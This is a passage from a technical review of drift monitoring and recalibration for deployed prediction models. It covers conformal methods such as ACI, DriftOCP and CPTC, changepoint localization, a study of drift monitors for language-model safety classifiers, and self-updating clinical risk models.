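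The diagnosis can also be wrong. When a mild input shift coincides with a change in the relation between input and outcome, both martingales can raise an alarm, which WATCH classifies as a severe input shift. An operator might then collect more data on older patients when the real cause is a new treatment. The input monitor also cannot detect a change in the relation that depends on something the model does not observe.

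A test with an explicit tolerance can miss gradual degradation if the operator resets the baseline after every update. With a tolerance of five points, three successive rises of four points can increase the risk by 12 points without an alarm. Comparing each new version's risk with the risk at first approval prevents this.

### Models that adapt themselves and outcomes that stay hidden

In test-time adaptation, the model itself changes after deployment, usually by learning from new inputs without labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) cites a study of this case, *Monitoring risks in test-time adaptation* (Schirmer and colleagues, 2025). The choice of reference again determines what a test can detect. In the earlier example of the broken sensor, the refitted model's errors are still 30% larger than at approval. Ranking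 them against the errors at approval detects this increase, but ranking them against the model's own recent errors does not. Running a frozen copy of the model shows how much the refitting has recovered.

When labels are unavailable, many monitors track a classifier's uncertainty instead of its errors. This is risky with adaptation methods that train the classifier to be more confident on new inputs, because the training itself lowers the uncertainty being tracked.

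If labels are scarce but not absent, prediction-powered inference can help. It fills in missing labels with a model's predictions and corrects for the resulting bias. Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference Through Conformal Prediction*, use prediction sets in place of single predictions and name the monitoring of deployed models as one application. Let $\phi$ be a loss that ranges over an interval of length $M$, and let $C(X)$ be a set that misses the true label with probability $e$. Then

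$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{y\in C(X)}\phi(y)\Big] - Me \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\phi(Y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{y\in C(X)}\phi(y)\Big] + Me .$$

If the set contains the true label, the true loss lies between the smallest and largest loss in the set. Otherwise, the error is at most $M$.

Suppose a second model produces prediction sets that miss the true label in 5% of cases. Its set contains only the label the monitored classifier chose in 60% of cases, contains that label and others in 20%, and excludes it in 20%. The classifier's error rate then lies between 15% and 45%, apart from sampling error. If the rate at approval was 10%, the lower bound justifies an alarm even though none of these cases has been labeled.

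The sets must come from a second model. A classifier's own sets normally include its first choice, so the smallest possible loss is always zero and the lower bound can never trigger an alarm. The sets' 5% miscoverage rate must also hold under drift. Csillag and colleagues suggest adaptive methods such as ACI for this, but these still need some labels. If ACI enlarges the second model's sets until only 8% exclude the classifier's choice, the lower bound falls to 3% and the alarm stops, even if the classifier is as bad as before.

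## Detecting change points and resetting the calibration

ACI adjusts its level after every outcome, so its misses soon stop being evidence of drift. A different design keeps the threshold fixed, tests whether it still covers 90% of outcomes, and recalibrates when the test fails. Because the threshold stays fixed until then, it can be used to detect drift without a separate frozen reference.

### DriftOCP, step by step

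Liang and colleagues call their version of this design DriftOCP. It divides the stream into stages, each lasting until the test detects drift, and divides each stage into rounds of 3, 9, 27, 81 outcomes and so on.

1. The first round of a new stage keeps the last threshold of the old stage. The very first stage starts with a threshold of zero.
2. Within a round, the threshold does not move.
3. After each outcome, at time $t$, the method computes the following statistic for every starting point $j$ since the round began:

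$$Z_{j,t}=\frac{\left|\sum_{l=j}^{t}(\text{err}_l-\alpha)\right|}{\sqrt{t-j+1}} .$$

4. If the statistic exceeds a limit $\sigma$ for any starting point, the method ends the round and begins a new stage with a round of three outcomes.
5. If the round ends without an alarm, the method picks the threshold at which the miss rate of that round's scores would have been closest to $\alpha$. The next round uses this threshold and is three times as long.

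The growing rounds supply more scores while conditions are stable, which makes the threshold more precise, and the method doesn't require knowing the length of the stream in advance. The sum in the statistic is how far the number of misses since time $j$ is above or below target. Chance alone makes this difference grow with the square root of the number of outcomes, so the method divides by that root. With a 10% target and a correct threshold, the ratio before taking the absolute value has a standard deviation of 0.3 for every starting point.

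The scan over starting points is necessary because errors can oscillate and cancel out. Suppose a threshold misses none of the first 100 outcomes in a round and 20 of the next 100. Over the whole round, 20 misses in 200 outcomes is exactly on target, so the statistic is zero. Starting the count at outcome 101 gives 10 misses too many and a statistic of 1.0, which is more than three standard deviations.

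Liang and colleagues set the limit to 4 in their simulations, or about 13 standard deviations. At the earliest, the alarm goes off after a run of at least 20 misses. If the errors shrink, it takes more than 1,600 hits in a row. The table applies this limit to the running example, assuming the round is long enough. The last column gives the total for ACI with the usual settings and exactly known old quantiles.

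| Growth in errors | Miss rate of the held threshold | Outcomes until the average path reaches the limit | Excess misses by then | Excess misses under ACI, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 13,000 | 460 | 6 |
| 30% | 20.6% | 1,430 | 151 | 13.5 |
| 100% | 41.1% | 165 | 51 | 20 |
| 300% | 68.1% | 47 | 28 | 20 |

Holding the threshold fixed therefore has a serious drawback when the drift is moderate. A limit of 1.5 would shorten the delay for 30% growth to about 200 outcomes, but six misses in ten outcomes would trigger a reset. That happens by chance in about one in 6,800 ten-outcome windows, and the scan also examines many other windows.

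### Training-conditional regret

Liang and colleagues judge methods by training-conditional regret, the sum of the expected coverage errors of the individual sets:

$$\text{regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\Big|P\big(Y_t\in C_t \mid \text{past data, random draws}\big)-(1-\alpha)\Big| .$$

No term in the regret can be negative, so wide intervals in one period cannot offset narrow ones in another. In the running example, keeping the old interval width after the errors grow by 30% adds 0.106 to the regret with each outcome.

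For a stream with $N$ abrupt changes, DriftOCP's regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{(N+1)\,T},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. A threshold based on $n$ scores has a coverage error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and these errors add up to about $\sqrt{m}$ over a stable stretch of $m$ outcomes. With $N+1$ stretches of equal length, the total is $(N+1)\sqrt{T/(N+1)}$, which equals the bound.

For smooth drift, let $K$ be the sum of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances between successive score distributions. This distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. The bound is then of the order of

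$$\sqrt{T}+K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

The exponents come from roughly balancing sampling error against drift. If a method recalibrates on blocks of $w$ outcomes, sampling error adds about $T/\sqrt{w}$ to the regret and drift within the blocks adds about $wK$. The sum is smallest when $w$ is about $(T/K)^{2/3}$, which makes both terms of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

Liang and colleagues also prove lower bounds of the same order. Any method that sets its threshold from past scores has at least this much regret on some stream with the given amount of drift. DriftOCP's regret therefore grows at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the observations are independent and the score functions come from separate data. A second version, for models that keep learning from the stream, has similar bounds if no single training case strongly affects the predictions.

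The upper bound requires a much higher limit than 4, namely $\sigma = 24\sqrt{\ln(4\tau)}$, where $\tau$ is the time at which the round began. With a 10% target, this limit rules out any alarm in the first 17,000 outcomes, even if every outcome misses. The simulations lasted only 10,000 steps, so they tested a more sensitive method than the one in the theorem.

Low regret does not guarantee useful prediction sets either. As an example, Liang and colleagues cut the range from 0 to 1 into many narrow cells and keep the first 90% of each. This comb-shaped set covers close to 90% of outcomes for any reasonably smooth distribution without using any data. The measure that exposed the empty-or-everything rule does not detect the problem with this set. The lower bound for models that learn online excludes it by allowing only sets made of a limited number of intervals.

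The main simulations compared DriftOCP with threshold-based ACI at three fixed step sizes and two decaying ones. The forecaster was a random forest trained on 500 cases and then kept fixed. The four settings were two jumps in noise, a steadily growing bias, steadily growing noise, and no change. ACI with large steps adapted quickly but fluctuated on stable data, while small or decaying steps lagged behind the changes. The best step size differed between settings, and an operator could pick it only in hindsight. DriftOCP's regret was comparable to that of the best ACI version in each setting.

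These changes were large. In the first setting, the noise standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 2 and then to 3.5. Liang and colleagues did not test DtACI, SAOCP or other methods that tune themselves, so the simulations establish an advantage over a badly chosen step size but not over these later methods.

### Predicting the regime

DriftOCP reacts to a change after it has caused misses, but some changes are predictable. Electricity demand, for example, behaves differently by day and by night. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (Sun and Yu, 2025) introduces CPTC, a method for such series. CPTC models the series as a switching dynamical system, in which a hidden regime determines how the series evolves, and predicts the probability of each regime at the next step.

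CPTC keeps separate calibration scores and an adapted level for each regime. It builds an interval for each regime, then combines the intervals of the most probable regimes, adding regimes until their total probability is at least 90%. If the model assigns a 95% probability to the night regime, the prediction set is the night interval. If it assigns 70% to night and 30% to day, the set includes both intervals. After the outcome is observed, CPTC draws a regime at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds the new score to that regime's collection and applies the ACI update to that regime's level.

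Sun and Yu describe joining the intervals as an approximation to a rule that keeps an answer only if the regimes whose intervals contain it have a total probability of at least 90%. If two regimes have probabilities of 70% and 30%, that rule keeps only answers in both intervals, and there may be none. The two rules gave similar results on their data, which is plausible if the model was usually almost certain of the regime.

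CPTC's long-run coverage converges to the target even if the regime predictions are poor, but its gain in speed depends on predicting the changes well. Sun and Yu report more robust coverage than earlier online methods at comparable interval widths on three synthetic and three real data sets.

When a known regime returns, CPTC can reuse that regime's calibration without a reset. An operator can also use the separate levels to see in which regime the model has become worse, though this takes longer for rare regimes. If a regime makes up a tenth of the stream, its level changes only about once in ten outcomes. CPTC has no category for a regime its model has never seen, so it adds the new regime's scores to the collections for old regimes.

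### When the date is known

Market operators and central banks often announce changes in advance. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, examines what a method can gain from restarting on the announced date. The gain depends on whether the user needs 90% coverage for the next interval or a 10% miss rate over a finished period.

To set the next interval, Li discards all scores from before the change date and takes the quantile of the new ones. If the $n$ new scores are independent, the expected coverage error is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and no method that knows the date can improve on that order. This error is one term of the regret sum. To control the miss rate over a whole period, Li restarts a threshold-based ACI from the quantile of all scores so far and temporarily uses larger steps. If the scores are bounded and the method's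 minimum width adds only a limited correction, the miss rate over the finished period is within order $1/n$ of the target. This result does not bound the coverage error of the next interval.

In one simulation, the mean of the data shifted by five standard deviations of the noise. At the 50th forecast after the shift, the restarted quantile had an average coverage error of 3.5 percentage points. AgACI, the best of five methods that were not given the date of the shift, had an error of 5.2 points, and ACI had an error of 8.1. When there was no shift, restarting anyway gave an error of 3.6 points, compared with 1.7 for DtACI.

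Restarting at real announcements helped much less. Li tested restarts at 38 US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, using daily changes in the ten-year Treasury yield. Ten days after a decision, the restarted quantile had an average error of 12.8 points, worse than all five comparison methods. DtACI had the lowest, at 6.8 points.

Only one of nine announced changes in power markets and at a central bank was large enough to make a gain from restarting ACI detectable. It was Australia's move to five-minute electricity settlement in October 2021, after which a fixed 90% interval covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days. Even after that change, every method's coverage error at the 50th forecast was at least 45 percentage points.

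Li measures the size of a change by how far the 90% quantile of the scores moves, in standard deviations of the old scores. In simulations, restarted ACI did no better than ordinary ACI for shifts up to 1.06, but did better for shifts of 1.89 or more. The 30% growth in errors in the running example is a shift of about 0.8, so restarting ACI would probably not help, even if the operator knew exactly when the change happened.

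### Recalibration that did nothing

Safety classifiers screen prompts to language models for harmful content. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong tests a monitor that compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen reference, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The monitor needs no labels, which seldom arrive in time. Leong tested 800 configurations, combining four classifiers, five kinds of shift, 20 random seeds and the two window lengths. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones.

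In 86.8% of configurations, the monitor raised an alarm only after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With the shorter window, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts. The monitor eventually raised an alarm on every shifted stream, so in the other 13.2% of configurations it raised one before the shift or on the matching stream. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless. The result therefore measures how fast the monitor detects a large artificial change in scores, not whether it detects a loss of accuracy.

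The monitor performed worse under subtler conditions. When shifted prompts made up a constant share of the stream, that share had to be at least 20% for the monitor to detect them in 80% of runs. On a mixture of harmless prompts from several sources, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

After an alarm, a second component was supposed to restore the coverage of the classifier's prediction sets by weighting the old calibration scores. To find the weights, it trained a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a classifier uses to represent text. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated the two groups perfectly. It therefore scored every calibration prompt as completely unlike the new prompts, and all the weights fell to the minimum of 0.1. Equal weights don't change the relative influence of the old scores, so the recalibration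 did almost nothing, and it produced no error message.

The usual diagnostic for weights is the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which was at its maximum of 300 for these three classifiers. A high value normally suggests that the weights are reliable, but here it revealed that they were all the same. Leong then reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions by principal component analysis. On jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, close to the 90% target. Leong did not repeat this coverage test for the third classifier or for other shifts. Since all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the shifted ones counted as harmful, the weighting method's assumptions did not hold in any case.

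### The costs of a reset

After a genuine change, the first problem is a shortage of new scores. If DriftOCP uses the smallest threshold that satisfies its selection rule, it picks the largest score when it has three and the second largest when it has nine. The ranks of these thresholds determine their average coverage on stable data.

| Outcomes after the alarm | New scores used for the threshold | Average coverage |
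|---|---|---|
| 4 to 12 | 3 | 75.0% |
| 13 to 39 | 9 | 80.0% |
| 40 to 120 | 27 | 85.7% |
| 121 to 363 | 81 | 89.0% |

These rounds produce about ten excess misses in total. In the running example, the old interval still covered 79.4% after the errors had grown by 30%, so the reset makes coverage slightly worse at first. Split conformal prediction with its usual correction would avoid this undercoverage, but its intervals would be infinite until nine new scores had arrived.

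A false reset has the same drawback as a correct one but no benefit, because the discarded scores were still valid. Frequent false resets keep the method short of data. Li shows that a false reset can increase the expected error in interval width by a factor on the order of $\sqrt{H/n}$, where $H$ is the total number of scores and $n$ is the number since the reset. With 1,000 scores in total and 50 since the reset, that factor is about 4.5.

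The test can miss slow drift entirely. If errors grow by 10% from one DriftOCP round to the next, a round shorter than about 13,000 outcomes is unlikely to raise an alarm. Each new threshold compensates for the growth in the previous round. After three such steps, the errors are 33% larger, but coverage has never been far below target and the log contains no alarm.

Finally, a reset removes the old baseline. Once DriftOCP has calibrated on the larger errors, it tests only whether they grow further.

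### Which data to keep

DriftOCP calibrates only on outcomes that arrive after the alarm. In the running example, if the errors grow at outcome 4,000 and the alarm comes at about 5,430, DriftOCP ignores about 1,430 scores from the new conditions. An operator who knew when the change happened could use those scores immediately.

Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, construct a confidence set for the date of the change after any detector has raised an alarm. They test each candidate date in two directions:

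- If the change came later than the candidate date, the data from that date to the alarm contain both old and new conditions. A test martingale that runs forward from the date looks for this mixture.
- If the change came earlier, the data before the candidate date are mixed. A second martingale runs backward from the date to find out.

A date stays in the set unless the evidence against it exceeds a limit. That limit depends on the probability that the detector would have run that long without a false alarm. The operator has to calculate this probability or estimate it, for instance by simulation.

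Suppose the set runs from outcome 3,900 to outcome 4,150. The operator can treat earlier scores as old and later scores as new, and leave out those in between. The new calibration then has 1,280 scores, enough to skip DriftOCP's short rounds. The old scores can serve as the frozen reference.

The guarantee covers the date of the change, conditional on the change having happened before the alarm. It does not cover prediction sets built from the selected scores. An alarm tends to follow an unlucky run of misses, so the scores just before it are probably a little too large on average. The operator should therefore check the new threshold on later outcomes.

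*Conformal changepoint localization* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) proposes a method called CONCH for locating a change point in a finished record, such as last year's forecasts. For each candidate date, CONCH separately shuffles the data before the date and the data after it. If the date is correct, these shuffles do not alter the distribution of the record. CONCH then scores how plausible the date looks in the real record and in each shuffled one. For a 90% confidence set, it rejects the date if the real score ranks in the lowest 10%.

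CONCH needs a record of fixed length, so it is not valid for data that end at an alarm. It also assumes the record contains exactly one change, so it cannot establish whether a change occurred. Neither method gives a meaningful date for gradual drift.

### What to store with a reset

A reset leaves a dated event that someone can compare with a software update, a new supplier or a change in the weather, whereas continuous adjustment leaves a series of small steps, none of which marks the change. But DriftOCP records such an event only if the alarm comes before the round ends. If the errors grow by 30% at outcome 4,000, the round in progress runs until outcome 9,840, which leaves time for an alarm. If they grow by the same amount at outcome 400, the round ends at 1,092, typically before the statistic reaches the limit, and the next threshold adjusts to the larger errors. The log therefore has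 to include scheduled threshold changes as well as alarms.

For a reset to be useful later, the operator needs to store:

- the time of the alarm and the range of plausible dates for the change;
- the number of hits and misses since the starting point that triggered the alarm, because DriftOCP also resets when there are too few misses;
- the thresholds before and after, with the number of scores behind each, and the later thresholds once more data have arrived;
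- the old calibration scores and the version of the model, so that someone can reconstruct the frozen reference;
- any weights used in the recalibration and their effective sample size.

The log also needs the threshold from the day of approval, because several small increases can add up to a large one.

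## Clinical risk models that recalibrate themselves

Clinical risk models give each patient a probability, such as a 20% risk of kidney injury during a hospital stay. When the probabilities stop matching what happens to patients, hospitals and developers can correct them on a schedule, after an alarm or automatically after every outcome. As with ACI, these corrections can hold one measure of quality steady while another gets worse.

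The correction holds calibration steady, meaning the agreement between predicted risks and event rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. The correction does not improve discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients who will have the event above those who will not. The usual measure is the AUC, or c-statistic, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

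A model can be good at discrimination and bad at calibration. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a thyroid cancer model whose AUC was close to 0.90 on patients from another location, although the number of events was only 61% of what it predicted. Conversely, a model that gives every patient the average risk predicts the right number of events but has an AUC of 0.5.

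### Logistic recalibration on ten patients

The standard correction changes a stated risk $p$ into a new risk $p'$ through the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the risks don't change. *Learning from drops* explains that adjusting the intercept $a$ corrects for a different baseline risk, and adjusting the slope $b$ as well changes how far apart the risks are. As long as $b$ is positive, the ranking of patients by risk stays the same, so the AUC does too.

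Suppose ten patients arrive before a drift and ten others after it, with the same ten stated risks.

| Stated risk | Event before the drift | Event after the drift | Recalibrated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | yes | no | 54% |
| 70% | yes | no | 41% |
| 60% | no | yes | 31% |
| 50% | yes | no | 23% |
| 40% | no | no | 16% |
| 30% | yes | no | 11% |
| 25% | no | yes | 9% |
| 20% | no | no | 7% |
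| 15% | no | no | 5% |
| 10% | no | no | 3% |
| **Average 40%** | **4 of 10** | **2 of 10** | **Average 20%** |

Before the drift, the model gives the higher risk to the patient who has the event in 21 of 24 pairs of one patient with the event and one without, an AUC of 0.875. After the drift, it does so in 9 of 16 pairs, an AUC of 0.56, and it predicts four events when two occur. Recalibrating with an intercept of −1.22 multiplies every patient's odds by 0.295 and lowers the average risk to 20%. A report comparing expected and observed events now shows two of each, but the AUC is still 0.56. This is a clinical example of masked decay, because the automatic adjustment keeps the monitored measure looking normal.

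Refitting the slope as well as the intercept gives $b = 0.16$, and all ten risks then lie between 16% and 25%. Ten patients are far too few to estimate a slope reliably, but when a score loses its connection to the outcome, the fitted slope generally shrinks towards zero and the risks bunch around the average. This bunching corresponds to wider prediction intervals. If a clinic gives preventive treatment above a risk of 30%, it treats three of the ten patients after correcting only the intercept and none after refitting both the intercept and the slope.

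An operator can therefore check for masked decay by monitoring the fitted slope and the AUC, which this kind of recalibration cannot repair. Neither measure is conclusive. For example, the AUC also falls when a ward stops admitting very low-risk patients, because the remaining patients are harder to tell apart.

### How hospital models drift

In large hospital cohorts, calibration has usually drifted more than discrimination. Davis and colleagues fitted seven models of acute kidney injury to 2003 admissions at US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. According to *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), all seven kept their discrimination but overpredicted risk. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.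 *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports AUCs of around 0.75 and a fall in the rate of kidney injury from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting the original rate would have overstated the average risk by about a quarter.

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) used seven methods to model death within 30 days, starting from 2006 admissions, in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*. Davis (2017) again found stable discrimination and overprediction that rose as event rates fell in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis on both outcomes. Recalibration is the right repair for patterns like these, because the models still rank patients well and only the level of predicted risk is wrong.

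Overprediction can even be a sign that results have improved. EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* cites data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Patients had become sicker by the score's measure, yet a smaller share of them died. Recalibrating EuroSCORE would give patients better estimates, but it would also remove the gap between predicted and observed mortality that showed how far results had improved.

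Recalibration can also hide worsening care. The VA uses a mortality model to find hospitals with more deaths than predicted, and *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System* reports that the VA recalibrates the model every year. This keeps comparisons between hospitals fair. But if care got worse at every hospital at once, the next recalibration would raise predicted deaths to match the observed ones, and no hospital would stand out. Only a comparison with an earlier version of the model would show the decline.

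Models in daily use also drift. The VA's CAN algorithm flags patients at high risk of hospitalisation or death. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found that both its true-positive and false-positive rates worsened between 2016 and 2021, most sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic. The drift also distorted a measure of palliative care quality, which uses the algorithm to identify high-risk patients. *Validation is not enough* found that calibration drifted substantially across several deployed systems while the AUC stayed acceptable for long periods. Missing inputs and delayed data were more closely associated with the decline than changes in the patient population were. Recalibrating a model to correct such a decline may therefore leave a broken data feed in place.

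Discrimination can also collapse. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five classifiers for chronic kidney disease on 400 patients from an Indian hospital and applied them to 97 patients from Boston. The AUC fell from 1.00 to between 0.48 and 0.58. The coverage of split conformal prediction sets with a 90% target fell to between 21% and 25%. For logistic regression, every set contained a single label and coverage was 23.7%, which equals the share of patients with the disease and is what the model would achieve by labelling everyone as ill.

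Eniolade did not test an online method, but the formula for two-label sets can be used to estimate what restoring coverage would require. If the single-label sets kept their error rate of 76.3%, 87% of patients would need a set containing both "disease" and "no disease". The transfer to Boston was a deliberate stress test. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing for every Boston patient and Eniolade filled them in from the Indian data, so the figures illustrate how bad a transfer can get rather than a typical result.

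### When to update, and by how much

Recalibration, like ACI, does some harm when nothing has changed. In simulations with a constant event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that every updating method left the calibration intercept and slope further from their ideal values than no updating did. When the event rate drifted, the intercept of the model that was not updated kept moving away from zero. Discrimination was the same under every method, including no updating, with a final average C-index (a version of the AUC for survival times) of 0.81.

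Waiting for evidence of drift can limit needless updates. *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that keeps a running estimate of the calibration curve, which gives the observed event rate at each predicted risk. The system adjusts the curve by gradient descent after each outcome and monitors the calibration error over a window whose length adapts to the data. When the error increases, the system raises an alarm and proposes a window of recent patients for updating the model. In simulations, these windows consisted mostly of patients who arrived after the drift began, which largely avoids mixing old and new scores.

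The size of the update is a separate choice. In *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (2019), Davis and colleagues present a test for choosing between no update, a new intercept, full recalibration and refitting, which accounts for small sample sizes. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarises a later application to kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation, in which the surveillance system retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice in six years, while the original model continued to overpredict. Each of these updates, like a reset, has a date that someone can investigate.

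Frequent updates may still give better predictions. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration did best and depended least on the window length. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for hospitalised COVID-19 patients that combine monitoring with updates on a sliding window of 2,000 patients. It compares five kinds of update, from a new intercept to retraining with a new choice of predictors. The window length was a compromise, since a shorter window follows changes faster but contains too few patients for some methods.

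A model's operators can also monitor the wrong measure. In 2022, Davis, Walsh and Matheny examined two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one for readmission and the other for suicidal behaviour. *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare* reports that the two showed different patterns of drift in the ratio of observed to expected events. That ratio is informative for a locked model, but intercept recalibration brings it back to one even if the model has become worse at ranking patients by risk.

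### Bayesian online recalibration

Automatic recalibration needs some protection against harmful updates. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) presents two methods that provide it. One of them, Bayesian logistic revision (BLR), starts with a normal distribution over the intercept and slope, centred on the values estimated at deployment. It updates this distribution by Bayes' rule after each outcome and averages over it to predict the next patient's risk.

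BLR assumes that the best intercept and slope never change. It therefore gives old and new outcomes equal weight, and after thousands of patients it responds slowly, much like ACI with shrinking steps. The second method, MarBLR, assumes that these values jump by a random amount with a small probability $\alpha$ (not a miscoverage level) at each step. It keeps more uncertainty about the parameters and adapts faster, but it also reacts more to chance variation.

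The guarantees concern the average log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened. Type I regret is how much worse the updated model does than the original left untouched. Type II regret is how much worse it does than the best sequence of updates in hindsight. For BLR with $d$ parameters and $T$ patients, the bound on Type I regret is of order

$$\frac{d}{T}\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{T}{d}\Big).$$

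With two parameters, this expression is 0.022 after 500 patients and 0.0017 after 10,000, leaving out constants. The bound holds for any sequence of patients, as ACI's coverage bound does. MarBLR's bound has an extra term that does not shrink as patients accumulate, because it allows for repeated changes. However, its Type II bound does not include the term that BLR's has for treating a changing target as fixed.

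Like long-run coverage, these guarantees hold on average. Feng and colleagues warn that an updated model can do worse than the original for a while or within a group of patients. Type I regret is also measured against a locked model that may itself have decayed badly, so a low value does not mean that the predictions are still good enough to use.

In simulations of 500 patients each, Feng and colleagues first recalibrated a locked model for a population made up of a minority group (20%) and a majority group. Their calibration index, which is ideally zero, averaged 0.910 for the locked model in their results table, though their abstract gives 0.828. With separate corrections for each group, BLR reduced the index to 0.265 and MarBLR to 0.241. With a single correction for everyone, MarBLR's index was 0.176 in the majority but 0.590 in the minority. Separate corrections improved the minority's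 index to 0.498 but worsened the majority's to 0.233. This matters in practice because hospitals usually maintain one common model for all their patients, as *Emerging algorithmic bias* notes.

Unlike recalibration, revision adds patient variables or a second model to the correction, so two patients with the same original score can receive different risks and the ranking can improve. After an initial shift in the simulated data, revision with BLR raised the average AUC from 0.767 to 0.800. When the data kept drifting, the locked model's AUC started at 0.85 and averaged 0.803. Revision raised that average only to 0.819, while the calibration index improved from 0.979 to 0.277. Someone who saw only the calibration figures would think the updates had removed most of the harm from drift.

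The test on real patients used 108,002 admissions to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospitals from 2012 to 2020. The task was to predict a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Feng and colleagues fitted a gradient-boosted tree model to the first 2,500 admissions and used the next 1,000 for the initial recalibration. In those 3,500 admissions, 4.1% of patients had the diagnosis, compared with 2.5% afterwards.

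| Method | Average AUC | Average calibration index |
|---|---|---|
| Locked model | 0.904 | 1.526 |
| Recalibration with BLR | 0.906 | 0.693 |
| Recalibration with MarBLR | 0.907 | 0.450 |
| Revision with three patient variables, MarBLR | 0.909 | 0.460 |
| Refitted model alone | 0.924 | 0.657 |
| Original and refitted models combined, BLR | 0.924 | 0.429 |
| Original and refitted models combined, MarBLR | 0.925 | 0.482 |

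Recalibration with MarBLR removed 70% of the calibration error and raised the AUC only slightly. The AUC can rise because the correction changes over time, which can reorder patients admitted on different dates. The larger rise in AUC, from 0.904 to 0.925, came from refitting the tree model on all earlier data every 270 admissions. The refitted model reached 0.924 without the Bayesian layer, and adding that layer mainly improved calibration.

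The corrections gradually lowered the predicted risks as the rate of diagnosis fell. But the outcome was a diagnosis code in the hospital's records, so either less disease or a change in how doctors code it would have led to the same corrections. Someone tracking the intercept could notice the change but couldn't determine its cause from the intercept alone.

### When treatment changes the outcome

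A risk model can look wrong because its warning helped the patient. For example, the sepsis system TREWS estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care, and clinicians who receive its alerts order antibiotics sooner. If the antibiotics work, the predicted shock does not happen.

Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk without extra treatment. Clinicians treat 80 of them and the treatment halves their risk, so 24 events occur instead of 40. A system that recalibrates on these outcomes lowers the predicted risk to 24%, although the risk without treatment is still 40%. Clinicians may then treat fewer patients, which would raise the number of events again. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of monitoring after deployment, cites a 2025 study in which monitoring that accounted for this kind of feedback could avoid harmful retraining.

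Monitoring only the patients who received standard care avoids outcomes altered by extra treatment, but these patients are not a fair sample, because clinicians mostly leave low-risk patients untreated. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this biases the AUC and the misclassification rate. Both can change as clinicians come to trust the model more, even if the model stays the same. Calibration at each level of predicted risk is safer to monitor, and Feng and colleagues prove that monitoring it remains valid under either of two conditions.

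Conditional exchangeability requires that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. It holds if clinicians act on the model's prediction alone. If they also use other recorded information, such as a laboratory result, the monitor has to adjust for that information too.

Under time-constant selection bias, clinicians can use unrecorded information as long as its effect stays the same. Suppose a group of patients has a stated risk of 30%, and this is correct, but clinicians recognise and treat the sicker ones, so only 25% of the untreated have the event. If the rate among the untreated later rises to 35% and the five-point gap has not changed, the risk in the whole group has also risen by ten points, because the gap cancels out when the two periods are compared. If clinicians instead get better at spotting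 the sicker patients, the rate among the untreated falls even though the population's risk has not changed.

Under both conditions, a self-updating model must not learn from the patients used to monitor it, because their past outcomes would then influence the predictions under test. The operator therefore has to split incoming patients between updating and monitoring, which leaves fewer for each.

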